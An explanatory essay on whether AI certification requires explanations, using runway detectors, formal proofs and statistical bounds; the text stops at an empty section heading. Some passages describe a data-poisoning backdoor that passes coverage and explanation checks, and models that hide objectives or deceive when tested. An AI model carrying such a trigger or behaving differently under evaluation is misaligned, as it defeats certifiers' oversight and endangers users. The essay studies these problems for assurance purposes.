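# Explanation in AI Certification: Whether It Is Required, and How Narratives Connect Safety Evidence to Expert Review

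## What does it mean to say that AI certification requires an explanation?

Certification is a formal statement by an independent body that a system meets set requirements for a stated use. Airliners and trains need some form of this approval before they can carry passengers, and engineers now want to put machine learning into both. Machine-learning software learns its behaviour from examples instead of following instructions a programmer wrote, which makes it hard to inspect. An engineer can read every number in a trained neural network and still not know why it mistook a shadow for a cow. Many people conclude that nobody should certify such a system without an explanation. Much of the disagreement about whether they are right comes from confusing the several meanings that "explanation" and "required" each have here.

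*Conformity assessment* (2020), a standard from the international bodies ISO and IEC, defines the official terms. A review considers whether the tests and other checks were suitable and adequate. A decision is the conclusion that follows, that the requirements have or have not been shown to be met. Attestation is the issuing of a statement based on that decision. Certification is attestation by a third party, meaning a body that is independent of the provider and has no interest in using the product. If the provider issues the statement itself, this is called a "declaration".

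Much of what people call AI certification is actually self-declaration. The European Union's AI Act lists high-risk uses, and for all of them except biometrics, the text in *Article 43 conformity assessment* has providers check their own systems through "internal control". (An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has since changed the article, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page.) A provider that assesses itself may still write an excellent explanation, but it does not have to convince an independent body.

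### Who decides, and on what evidence

Suppose a developer builds a camera system that warns train drivers of obstacles on the track. The developer decides how to build it, what to claim about it and which evidence to submit. An independent assessor decides whether the evidence supports the claims. Domain experts in signalling and train driving judge whether the tests resemble a real railway and whether the remaining risk is tolerable. The authority decides whether to issue the certificate and for which conditions of use, and can later suspend or withdraw it. The railway operator and its drivers decide how much to rely on the system.

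One person may hold two of these roles. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from aerospace, rail and car firms, describes how the authority in European rail practice relies on the opinion of an independent expert. That expert examines the safety demonstration and may ask for more evidence if it does not give enough confidence. Certification therefore depends heavily on whether one competent outsider can follow what the developer has submitted. Ordinary users cannot realistically verify for themselves whether a language system treats people fairly, as *Fairness Certification for Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models* (Freiberger and Buchmann, 2024) points out. They can rely on a certificate instead, provided that someone checked the system before it was issued.

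The evidence in front of these people is of three main kinds:

- Formal evidence is mathematical proof. In formal verification, an engineer proves that a model of the system satisfies a precisely written property. For the camera system the property might be that, on a given set of images, no change in brightness up to a fixed limit turns "obstacle" into "clear track".
- Statistical evidence comes from testing, and its usual product is a statistical bound, an upper limit on the failure rate at a stated level of confidence. If the camera system misses nothing in 3,000 independent trials, its miss rate is below about 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, because a system that missed obstacles at that rate would get through 3,000 trials without a miss only about 5% of the time.
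- Expert judgement covers what neither of these reaches, such as a signalling engineer's opinion that the list of test obstacles has no serious gaps.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts evidence more finely, into seven families that include field data and comparisons with other systems. The coarser division is enough for the question of explanation, since a railway expert will usually be familiar with judgement but not with proofs.

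A pile of evidence does not announce what it adds up to. For that, developers in many safety-critical industries write a safety case, also called an assurance case: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, locates the novelty in the explicit argument, because older guidelines essentially list the evidence that a developer must produce and leave it there. A safety case for the invented camera system, cut down to three lines, might read:

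- Claim: the system is acceptably safe as an aid to drivers on this line, in daylight, at up to 60 km/h.
- Evidence: it missed no obstacle in 3,000 staged trials on the line.
- Argument: the trials matched the obstacles and light that drivers meet there, and a miss rate below 1 in 1,000 is tolerable because the driver is also watching.

Most of what an outsider can usefully attack is in the last line. A driver who has never heard of a confidence level can still ask whether anyone tested the system against a low winter sun, or whether drivers keep watching once they have a machine to do it for them. (A full safety case breaks the argument down much further, into claims, the warrants that tie evidence to them, and the defeaters that would undo them.)

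### What there is to explain

A model explanation is an account of how an AI model produces its outputs. For the camera system, it could be a heat map that marks in red the pixels that pushed the network towards "obstacle". An evidence explanation is an account of why test results, proofs and analyses support a safety claim. The argument line above is the start of one. The two kinds of explanation are nearly independent, though people often confuse them. A developer could understand the network completely but have tested it on the wrong railway, while another could have an excellent set of trials for an opaque network.

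The driver needs a different kind of explanation, because when an alarm sounds or the system hands back control, he or she has seconds to grasp the situation and act. Delseny and colleagues argue that such an operator does not need to understand the model's internal logic, and that trying to convey it may do harm by slowing the reaction. The useful information is the system's function and limits, the reason for the handover and the actions still available. They reach the opposite conclusion for a doctor who reviews a diagnosis proposed by a model. The doctor has time and has to choose among several possible diagnoses, so he or she must understand why the model favoured one. How much model explanation a user needs therefore depends on the job, and a general rule probably could not cover both people.

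Regulators have mostly written about the model and the operator. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines explainability as a capability to give people understandable and relevant information on how an AI application produces its results, and it counts certification authorities among those who need it. Under that definition, a clear account of why 3,000 trials are enough would not count as explainability. The difference is only one of labels, since EASA asks for plenty of evidence under other headings, but a reader who searches a regulation for "explainability" will learn little about evidence explanations.

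Either kind of explanation can take several forms. A narrative explanation is connected prose that a domain expert can follow and question. Rushby mentions narrative description as one possible form for the rationale behind a body of evidence, but engineers have come to favour structured arguments, often drawn as diagrams of boxes and arrows. So someone could accept that certification needs an evidence explanation and still deny that it needs prose.

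### What "required" can mean

Sometimes people mean that the safety claim does not logically follow without an explanation. The camera trials took place in the past, with dummies on the track, and the claim is about next year's traffic, so the argument needs a true premise connecting the two. It is less clear that anyone has to write that premise down. A system whose trials really were representative is just as safe if the developer never says so, although nobody else can then know that they were. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) gives a sharper result for model explanations. It proves that two models can be identical on every check computed from their inputs, outputs and correct answers before deployment and still behave differently once conditions change. Certifying against this class of failure therefore takes evidence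 about the model's decision mechanism.

Other people mean that a law or standard requires an explanation, so an authority can refuse a certificate to a developer who doesn't supply one. Such a requirement may be wise, but the explanation may also go unread.

Sometimes the point is practical. Reviewers have limited time and particular training, and they may be unable to judge the evidence unless somebody explains it to them. Whether they need an explanation depends on who they are. A panel of statisticians could probably work from the camera system's raw trial data, while a panel of train drivers would need someone to explain it. This is the only sense of "requires" that experiments on reviewers can test directly.

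An explanation is a structural requirement, rather than a helpful addition, if certification cannot serve its purpose without it. Logical or practical necessity could make it one, but a legal demand alone does not, because legislators can demand things that serve no purpose.

Aircraft software shows how much the answers can differ. Developers of commercial aircraft software follow guidelines known as DO-178C, which set 71 objectives for the most critical software. According to Rushby, the document contains no explicit rationale for its methods. A developer who follows them therefore does not have to explain why meeting the 71 objectives makes the software good enough, but one who proposes an alternative method must supply a rationale. In practice, reviewers seem to have managed very well without that explanation. Rushby wrote in 2015 that investigators had traced no serious airplane incident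 to faulty software, though they had traced some to faulty requirements for that software.

The evidence still needs a reason behind it. If meeting the objectives does secure good software, there must be a reason why, and Rushby suggests that a sound argument guided the committee that drew them up, though the committee never wrote it down. Reviewers could leave that argument unstated as long as each new aircraft resembled the last and the safety record supported the method. The record is a much weaker guide to a new kind of system. Delseny and colleagues observe that the aviation standards predate mature machine learning and cover its peculiarities poorly. The practical answer to whether certification requires an explanation can therefore change from "no" to "yes" when the technology changes, even if the guidelines stay the same.

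### Accurate explanations and convincing ones

An explanation given to a certifier can be good in two ways, by being faithful or by being plausible. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper on software that processes human language, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) asked their colleagues to stop confusing the two. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reports what it describes, which in their paper is a model's reasoning process. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to its reader.

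It is easy to produce explanations that are plausible but not faithful. Developers can train a separate text generator on human-written explanations and attach it to a model. The generator will produce sentences that people like, but nothing in its training ties them to what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a reason, and believes that the reason is the model's own. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome in that case. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adds that persuasive explanations of this kind can hide a language model's reliance on spurious correlations.

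Checking whether an explanation helps people does not show whether it reflects how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would follow the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked. Asking experts to rate the explanation would not settle this either, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge it would not need the explanation.

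Researchers test faithfulness by interfering with the model or its input. They delete the words an explanation marks as most important and check whether the model's output changes, or they scramble the model's weights and check whether the explanation changes. If the explanation stays the same after the weights are scrambled, the method cannot have been explaining that model. These tests are mostly useful for detecting unfaithful explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that anyone will find a strictly faithful explanation, because every explanation simplifies. They prefer to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task and range of inputs.

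An explanation can also be faithful without being plausible. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes two programs: one turns a model's internal state into text, and the other reconstructs the state from that text. The programs could end up using a private code in which ordinary words stand for something else. The reconstruction would then be exact, but no human could understand the text.

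*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes a more everyday case, the accurate explanation of a mistake. If a heat map shows that the camera network reported "clear track" because of a patch of snow beside the rails, the explanation looks absurd, and that absurdity makes it valuable to a certifier. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that plausibility varies with the reader. A layperson may be convinced by the technical language in a medical explanation, while a doctor notices the flawed reasoning.

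Both qualities also apply to evidence explanations, but their faithfulness is easier for a reviewer to check. A reviewer cannot look inside a network to see whether a heat map is faithful. But if a developer writes that the 3,000 trials included a low winter sun, the reviewer can ask for the test log and look up the dates. Even if the explanation is faithful and describes every trial correctly, the trials may still be too few or too easy to support the claim.

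## What do a proof and a failure rate leave for experts to judge?

The result of a set of trials does not contain the facts needed to judge whether the set was too small or too easy. One example is a runway detector, which aviation engineers are working on now. The software takes images from a camera on the aircraft and marks where the runway is. The landing system then works out the aircraft's position from that mark, so a mistake in the mark can affect every later step, according to *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025). *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, covers a similar system whose software is at level A, the strictest level, which applies where a failure could be catastrophic.

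### 3,000 images without a failure

Suppose a company's detector finds the runway in all 3,000 test images. The bound on its failure rate is the same as for the train camera, which also had 3,000 trials without a failure, and the derivation shows what the bound depends on.

Let p be the chance that the detector fails on one image. It passes that image with probability 1 − p. If the images are independent of each other, it passes all 3,000 with probability (1 − p)^3000. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

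(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.000998

That is about 0.1%. (There is a handy shortcut: after n trials with no failures, the bound is roughly 3/n.)

The 95% describes the testing method, not this particular detector. Suppose a company built twenty versions, each of which fails on one image in 1,000, and tested each on fresh images. It would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one test with no failures to show the authority. A reviewer therefore needs to know how many versions the company tried.

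The calculation also treats the images as independent. Suppose they came from 30 flights, with 100 images from each. The runway, weather and camera hardly change during one approach, so later images add little information to the first. If the flights are the independent units, the company has run 30 trials rather than 3,000, and the bound becomes 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 9.5%. This bound applies to the share of flights on which the detector fails at least once in 100 images. The failure rate per image could be as high if the detector fails on every image from those flights.

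The right bound probably lies in between. Survey statisticians use a rough correction that divides the number of images by 1 + 99r, where r measures how strongly failures within a flight are correlated. If r is 0.1, the 3,000 images count as about 275 independent ones, and the bound is about 1.1%. The company cannot estimate r from this test, because the test produced no failures that could show how they cluster. Somebody who knows cameras and landings has to judge what value of r is reasonable.

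Then there are the conditions that the company never tested. The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work and for which someone has assessed it. Suppose 5% of the images in real use will come from outside the tested conditions, for instance from runways under snow, and nobody knows anything about the detector's performance there. In the worst case it fails every time, and the overall bound is

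0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 100% ≈ 5.1%.

More images of dry runways barely help. Even an infinite number of them, with no failures, would leave the bound at 5%. If the 30-flight problem applies as well, the bound is about 14%. In all of these cases, the company's results sheet would show 3,000 images and no failures.

One pilot might object that the worst case is too pessimistic because a snowy runway usually has visible lights, and another from northern Norway might object that the 5% is much too low. The authority could also limit the certificate to dry runways. The 0.1% would then hold, provided that crews switch the detector off when it snows.

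### What counts as a failure

The same failure rate per image can mean different risks for a landing. If the camera takes 600 images during an approach and the detector misses one in 1,000 at random, about 45% of approaches will include at least one miss. Those misses may not matter, because the next image arrives a fraction of a second later. But a detector that works on 999 approaches and misses every image on the thousandth has the same failure rate, and that one approach could kill people. The company also had to decide how far the mark could be from the true runway edge before it counted as a miss. The right limit depends on how much error the rest of the landing system can tolerate, which an image-recognition specialist may not know.

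The company can also improve its score without changing the detector, for example by leaving out blurred images on the ground that even a human couldn't say where the runway was. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) measured the effect of this kind of filtering in a different task. She had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sort 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, using eight reasonable set-ups. Counting only the questions on which all eight agreed raised the main set-up's accuracy from 69.6% to 79.0% without changing any labels. The eight set-ups had nearly the same accuracy, between 68.2% and 70.3%, yet 24.3% of the questions got different labels depending on the set-up. Two runway detectors with the same score could likewise fail at different airports.

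### One failure in a million

An authority may well want a much lower rate than 0.1%. To show at 95% confidence that the detector fails at most once in a million trials, the company needs a number of trials n for which

(1 − 0.000001)^n = 0.05,

which gives just under three million, all without a failure. One failure along the way raises the requirement to about 4.7 million. If the trials have to be separate landings, a fleet that makes 1,000 landings a day would need more than eight years, and strictly speaking the count starts again whenever the company retrains the detector. Aviation can be far more demanding than this. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, give the limit for a safety-critical function such as flight control as one failure in a billion working hours. A test without failures would have to last about three billion hours, or some 340,000 years for a single aircraft.

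Engineers can run fewer trials if they accept more assumptions. Levy and Perl want authorities to certify AI systems by statistical bound, and their tool, RoMA, works by extrapolation. It makes many random changes to an image and records the network's confidence in its highest-scoring wrong answer each time. It then fits a bell curve to these scores, rescaling them if necessary, and calculates the probability that a wrong answer would score above a set limit. This takes far fewer trials than waiting for rare failures, but it depends on the scores following a bell curve, and Levy and Perl accept that they don't always do so. RoMA tests the fit statistically, but a few thousand scores can fit a bell curve well in the middle and still be a poor guide to one-in-a-million events.

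### What a proof takes for granted

A proof seems to avoid these problems because it covers every case, not just a sample. Suppose the company proves that, for each of its 3,000 images, the detector never loses the runway when the image is uniformly brightened or darkened by up to 10%. The result holds for every brightness in that range, including those nobody tested.

A reviewer would still have to judge whether the proved property is the right one. Nobody can define mathematically what a runway looks like, so engineers prove a related property that they can define. A low sun washes out one corner of an image and leaves the rest dark, and the proof does not cover this because it assumes the image brightens evenly.

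Mathematicians have recently had a lot of practice with this problem, because many of them now write proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right and that Lean accepts as a well-formed statement. It is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The post also reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems OpenAI published with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. For another theorem, the classification of finite simple groups, the meaning of the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of some of the groups involved, and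 thought the best evidence for the statement was that Lean had accepted a proof of it.

That reassurance applies much less to safety properties. When someone misstates a famous theorem, the result tends to be false, so the attempt to prove it fails and the mistake is noticed. A mistake in stating a safety property can easily make the property weaker instead, and therefore easier to prove. For example, a company could prove without much trouble that its detector never reports a runway in a completely black image.

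The reviewer would also have to compare the proof with the real aircraft. A proof about changes in brightness doesn't cover a raindrop on the lens. And if the company proved its property for the network on a workstation and then compressed the network to fit a small onboard computer, the proof is about a different program from the one the aircraft runs.

### Copilot Verifier

These gaps also appear in real engineering, even where the proofs are good. Copilot, which is unrelated to the AI assistants of the same name, is a language for writing monitors. These are small programs that watch an aircraft in flight and raise an alarm, for instance when it is about to switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. The monitors don't use machine learning, but they are one way to guard a component that engineers can't assure by traditional means, and machine-learning components often can't be assured that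 way. Copilot translates each monitor into the programming language C, and the C code runs on the aircraft.

Scott, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, describe Copilot Verifier, a tool that proves the translation correct. It shows that the monitor and the C code start in matching states, and that every step from matching states leads to matching states and sets off the same alarms. The tool found several bugs in Copilot, including one where the C code gave the sign of zero as 1 instead of 0.

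Scott and colleagues' teaching example is a thermostat that averages the last five temperature readings, turns the heating on below 18°C and turns it off above 21°C. The proof consists of 5 small claims about the starting state and 44 about each later step, 30 of which only establish that the program never reads outside its own memory. None of the 49 concerns whether 18°C is a sensible temperature, so the proof would still have succeeded if an engineer had typed 81 by mistake. Scott and colleagues distinguish verification, which checks whether the code matches the monitor's specification, from validation, which checks whether the monitor enforces what its designers intended. Their tool handles only verification.

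A more serious example is a monitor that warns when a drone gets too close to another aircraft. The tool completed the proof in less than a second. The distances and times that define "too close" come from outside the program, so the proof holds for any values, even useless ones. Someone who knows air traffic has to choose the values, and the proof would not help with that choice. The tool also doesn't normally analyze the results of calculations with decimals. It checks that the C code performs the same operations in the same order as the monitor, but not that the rounded answer is close to the true distance.

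The proof also assumes that the functions that respond to an alarm, which someone else writes, never overwrite the monitor's memory. Engineers may tell the tool to assume that a sensor reading never reaches its maximum value. If the sensor on the aircraft can reach that value, the proof no longer applies.

The tool checks code compiled without optimisations, because optimisation rearranges the program in ways the tool cannot handle. Users may turn optimisations back on for the flight version, but Scott and colleagues leave it to them to make sure that their compiler doesn't change what the program does.

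An auditor who saw only the tool's normal output would know none of this, because that output gives just the number of claims proved and a statement that the C code matches the monitor. Scott and colleagues write that the evidence "must be understood and accepted by human auditors", and that the formulas behind it are hard for a person to analyse unless something links them back to the requirements. So they added a setting that prints each claim with a plain description of its purpose, and sketched how these might fit into a diagram of the whole argument that also records the assumptions. Their view is the opinion of people who build such tools, not the result of an experiment on auditors, and they say they are still working on making the evidence acceptable. To justify flying the monitors on NASA drones, they submitted the proof together with randomised tests for crashes and measurements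 of time and memory use.

### An undisputed proof that still needed interpreting

A November 2026 case from cryptography is an unusually clean comparison. It involved machine-checked proofs, standards already in use and readers fully qualified to understand both, though it had nothing to do with certifying AI.

Anthropic published four papers of AI-discovered results on lattice cryptography, with proofs in Lean. Lattice cryptography protects data using math problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. NIST, the US standards agency, has based its ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards on it, and most web browsers already support ML-KEM. The main theorem describes a quantum computer attack on a family of lattice problems that includes the kind these standards use. It shows that as the problems get bigger, the computation the attack needs grows far more slowly than cryptographers had believed.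 Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) notes that news coverage described the result as cracking advanced encryption. It also points out that a formally correct proof need not match every claim in the published papers.

In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, worked out what the theorem meant for the standards. The size of these problems depends on n, the size of each component, and k, the number of components. The theorem describes what happens as n grows without limit, but the standards keep n at 256 and gain strength by increasing k, which increases the computation the new attack needs. CIRG estimated that, at the sizes in use, even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few for the attack to succeed against the weakest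 versions. Older attacks need much less computation, and even those are far out of practical reach.

The panel made the estimate separately from the theorem, with help from AI models. The theorem also does not show whether a better version of the attack will threaten the standards. CIRG expected the attack to improve soon but left open whether the improvements would matter in practice. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, thought NIST was best placed to determine what the results meant for the standards, and that doing so would take weeks or months. Two days later, NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

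All three agreed that the standards were not broken, but they gave different advice. Ryan told organisations planning to adopt them to watch for further guidance. CIRG recommended going ahead, at the highest security level each application could support and preferably in combination with a different kind of cryptography. NIST wanted organisations to speed up adoption. They differed partly because Ryan wrote before NIST had commented. The advice also depends on how much a rushed change might break and how dangerous it is to stay with older systems, neither of which the theorem covers.

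The comparison with cryptography has limits. A safety proof usually concerns one particular program, so the gap between "as n grows" and "at n = 256" will seldom arise in certification. The cryptographers could also read the mathematics themselves, and mostly other people needed them to explain it. An aviation authority that receives a proof about a neural network may have nobody who can read it.

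### What more evidence can and cannot settle

Some of these gaps could be closed with enough money. The runway company could collect its images from 3,000 separate flights and test the detector in snow. Scott and colleagues plan to look again at CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness. Using it would remove the need to trust an ordinary compiler. New evidence usually brings its own, smaller assumptions, which is still an improvement.

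Testing and proof cannot establish how much risk is acceptable. Even Levy and Perl, who want a definite pass or fail from a statistical tool, have a competent authority first set the tolerable failure rate and the range of conditions, which they call a normative act. Yorke similarly argues that tests of public services can measure how much a system's answers vary, but not how much variation is tolerable for a given use. People also have to decide whether a missed image or a drop in brightness is a good enough stand-in for a dangerous landing. They can check that decision against accident records and further trials, but someone still has to decide whether those records are relevant.

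Experts can make these judgements only if they know a judgement is needed. A pilot who reads "3,000 images, no failures, 95% confidence" has no particular reason to bring up snow. The same pilot would probably bring it up at once if told that the images came from 30 flights in July. A statistician might prefer this information in a table of flights, dates and weather rather than in prose, and would spot the problem faster that way.

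## Can a system be certified without explaining how it works inside?

The company could fill many of the gaps in its July tests with more flights, without looking inside the detector. The best argument for looking inside is that some flaws don't show up in the results, however many tests the company runs in the same conditions. Shakhovska and colleagues state this argument precisely in what they call the separation theorem.

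### Two detectors with the same results

A small example with invented numbers shows how the theorem works. Suppose the runway detector calculates a score from three inputs: the sharpness of the runway's edges (a), the clarity of its centreline (b), and a signal (h) that is 1 when the camera's lens heater is on and 0 when it is off. The detector reports a runway if the score is above zero. The company has a sound version and a flawed one:

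sound: score = 3a + 4b

flawed: score = 3a + 4b − 12h

The heater stayed off during the July flights, so h was 0 in every test and both versions gave the same scores. On the first cold morning, the heater comes on. A clear view of the runway, with a and b both at 1, still scores 7 in the sound version, but in the flawed version it scores 7 − 12 = −5, and the detector reports no runway.

The versions' July results are identical, so no statistic calculated from those results can distinguish the versions. Shakhovska and colleagues use the term "prediction-side certificate" for any measure that depends only on the inputs, the correct answers and the model's outputs under the conditions of certification. Examples include accuracy and calibration, which compares a model's confidence with how often it is right.

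To describe the inside of the model, they use its sensitivity profile, a list of how strongly the score responds to each input. Fidelity, written F, measures how closely this profile matches a trusted reference profile. It is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, so it is 1 if they have the same proportions and falls towards 0 as they diverge. (This is not the same thing as faithfulness.) The profiles in the example are (3, 4, 0) and (3, 4, 12). With the sound version as the reference, the flawed one has

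F = (3×3 + 4×4 + 0×12) / (5 × 13) = 25/65 ≈ 0.38.

The theorem lets the reader choose any fidelity gap β between 0 and 1 and any loss of accuracy γ between 0 and ½. There are then two models, f and f′, a distribution of cases P for certification and another, P′, for deployment, such that:

- every prediction-side certificate has the same value for f and f′ under P
- F(f) = 1, but F(f′) ≤ 1 − β
- under P′, f′ is less accurate than f by at least γ.

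The proof generalizes the heater example. It uses an input v that is always 0 under P and has weight 0 in f and weight W in f′. The score of f′ is the score of f plus W × v, so the two models have identical scores under P. Raising W lowers the fidelity of f′ as far as desired, and switching v on often enough under P′ causes the chosen loss of accuracy. A test for the flaw that uses only the certification results will therefore flag the sound model and the flawed one equally often.

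Inputs usually vary at least a little in real tests, so Shakhovska and colleagues prove a second version, in which v has a small variance of at most ε² during certification. The prediction-side measures can now differ, but the difference approaches zero as ε does, while the fidelity gap remains. For an on-off signal such as the heater, an ε of 0.1 means that it was on in about one test flight in 100. A company that flew 30 test flights would have a 74% chance of never seeing it on. With 300 flights the chance drops to 5%, so more testing can expose a flaw that is nearly but not fully dormant.

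### What the experiments found

To check the theorem numerically, the researchers built a flawed model by putting a large weight on a dummy input. With that input off, the flawed model and a sound one were both 82.4% accurate and matched on every other measure of their predictions to within rounding error. Switching the input on cut the flawed model's accuracy to 40.9%. This confirms the algebra but does not show how often such flaws arise on their own.

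An attack on a text classifier is more informative. The classifier learned from 30,066 messages on Telegram channels that report on war, and its task was to predict which messages people would forward most. Shakhovska and colleagues planted a rare phrase in some of the popular training messages, so that the classifier came to treat it as a sign of popularity. They then added the phrase to unpopular messages. With the phrase in 80% of the popular training messages, the classifier mistook 88% of these altered messages for popular ones, up from 28% without planting. Its accuracy on validation data that also contained the phrase rose from 73% to 89%. The usual statistical check is coverage, which measures how often the classifier's set of possible answers includes the right one. In a separate run that certified the classifier on clean data only, coverage fell only from 90% to 89%, while the attack's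 success rate rose from 24% to 89%.

The researchers also measured how far the classifier's profile had drifted from that of a clean model. Drift has a correlation of 0.79 with the attack's success, but their figures give a correlation of 0.80 for accuracy, which does not quite support their claim that drift was the only signal that tracked the attack. A reviewer would, however, take rising accuracy as a good sign. More seriously, the strongest attack produced a drift of only 0.177, below their acceptable limit of 0.20, so the poisoned classifier would have passed the explanation check too.

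A list of what had changed would have been more useful than the score. Half of the twenty features that gained the most influence were fragments of the planted phrase, and anyone reading the list would probably have asked why.

Shakhovska and colleagues tried a similar attack on a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. With the phrase in a fifth of one class of training messages, the attack worked 99% of the time and coverage on clean data stayed between 88% and 90%. These percentages are rough because the researchers ran each strength of the attack only once. The explanation check found nothing, because they had calculated the model's sensitivities on clean messages, in which the phrase never appears. Even an auditor with full access to a model can therefore miss an attack by examining the model on the wrong inputs.

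They propose certifying a system only for the conditions in which both its predictions and its explanation pass, which they call the competence envelope. For the Telegram classifier, they required coverage of at least 88% and drift of no more than 0.20. The two checks failed under different conditions. A classifier trained on 300 messages from January had 91% coverage that month but a drift of 0.33. One trained on 4,000 messages had a drift of 0.13, but its coverage fell to 81% by May as the news changed.

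This supports explanation checks less than it appears to. Each classifier's drift score is the same in every month, apparently because it depends on weights that training fixed in January, so the score could not have responded to the changing news. And the classifier trained on 300 messages was 72% accurate in January, against 87% for the one trained on 4,000, so people could see that it was worse without looking inside it.

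### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is an existence proof. Shakhovska and colleagues say they are not claiming that deployed models typically contain a dormant input, but they note that planted triggers and rarely active sensors fit the description.

The fidelity score also requires a trusted reference, which a certifier may not have. In the theorem, f scores 1 because f itself is the reference. A certification body normally receives one model, with no trusted version to compare it with. If the company supplied the flawed detector's own profile as the reference, the detector would get a perfect score.

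The theorem requires information about the model's structure, but this need not be a readable explanation. It could be a table of weights or the output of another program. An engineer who saw −12 beside the heater signal would not need a paragraph explaining it. Whether a pilot on the review panel would need one is a separate question.

A tester could find the heater flaw from outside by switching on the heater. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only outputs sampled under the original conditions. Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that when outsiders cannot see a model's weights, gradients or activations, certification against this family of failures has to happen where someone can see them, such as in an audit at the vendor. That seems too strong for an input like the heater, which an engineer can name and switch on, but it is much more convincing for the planted phrase,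 since nobody can try every phrase.

The airline could also fit a monitor that hands control back to the pilots whenever conditions differ from those in the tests. The airline would not need to know what the network does with the heater signal, only that the signal was never on in July. Shakhovska and colleagues exclude such tools from the theorem because they work after deployment. They also built a monitor that runs without the correct answers. It let the Telegram classifier decline the 30% of messages that looked riskiest, which cut the error rate from 29% to 23%. However, most of the errors were in messages that looked safe enough to answer. A monitor would probably also have more trouble detecting one odd phrase in an ordinary message than a heater that is either on or off.

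### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Engineers were asking for explanations long before the theorem. Delseny and colleagues made explainability one of their seven main challenges for certifying machine learning. In *Explainable AI*, Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026) want certifiers to move from "trust by performance" to "trust by understanding". They compare explanation to a structural inspection, which shows why something holds together as well as how it has performed. They argue that a model that relies on physically sensible features is more likely to work in new conditions, so experts should check its explanations against conservation laws and known engineering limits. They also expect explanations to help investigators trace the cause of an accident and decide who is liable.

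Their article is a perspective piece without experiments. They admit that nobody would need to understand a perfect model to certify it, though they consider such a model utopian. They also warn that heat maps and similar tools can give a false sense of understanding.

Landgrebe (2022), a critic of explainable AI, gives a good example in *Certifiable AI* of what an inspection can find. An image classifier had learned to recognise horses by the notes printed on the photographs. Researchers discovered this by inspecting and grouping the classifier's heat maps. Adding the notes to pictures of cars made it classify the cars as horses. Ordinary tests would have missed the problem as long as the horses in the test photographs carried the same notes.

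The researchers got the idea from the heat maps, and an ordinary black-box test confirmed it. Explanations may be more useful to certifiers as a source of ideas to test than as evidence. A wrong heat map used this way wastes a test, but accepting one as proof could do much more harm.

### Claims that something is absent

A heater flaw is an accident, and somebody will find it as soon as they try the heater. A model that can tell when people are testing it is a harder problem. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) observe in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that a model which hides an objective during testing leaves the same record as one that never had it. This is close to the separation theorem, with the model's judgment that nobody is testing it in place of the heater signal.

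Their position paper concerns general-purpose AI models and the laws that govern them. They call a safety claim fragile if an independent party cannot reproduce the check, or if what testers saw does not support what the developer claims. A fragile claim may still be true. They accept behavioural tests as sufficient for limits on bias or robustness, and for showing that a model has some capability, but they object to using them to show that a model has no hidden objective or does not deceive.

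Evidence from inside a model can help detect deception. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment with linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. The probes caught between 95% and 99% of deceptive responses, with false alarms on 1% of honest ones. In another experiment, teams with interpretability tools were better at uncovering a model's hidden objective than a team without access to the data, although the data may account for some of their advantage. Outside verifiers seldom get the access these experiments required. A probe that recognises known examples of deception may also miss a kind that those examples didn't include.

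Seth and Sankarapu don't believe current interpretability can close the gap by itself. They propose a voluntary pilot for specific claims, for example that a model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons. The developer would submit a probe for such requests, an experiment showing which parts of the network the refusal depends on, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An independent verifier would repeat all of this in a secure computing environment, against thresholds set in advance, and publish the outcome even if the attempt failed. They think parts of this are feasible now for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not for the largest ones.

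The pilot is limited to claims that the verifier can check on a set of held-out examples. It could therefore strengthen a claim about refusals much more than a claim that no hidden objective exists, which is the kind that most worries Seth and Sankarapu. They also take seriously the objection that their method might replace one kind of fragile evidence with another. If the pilot cannot produce reproducible results, they say, governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to support rather than accept a certificate for something nobody can check.

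### Certifying from outside

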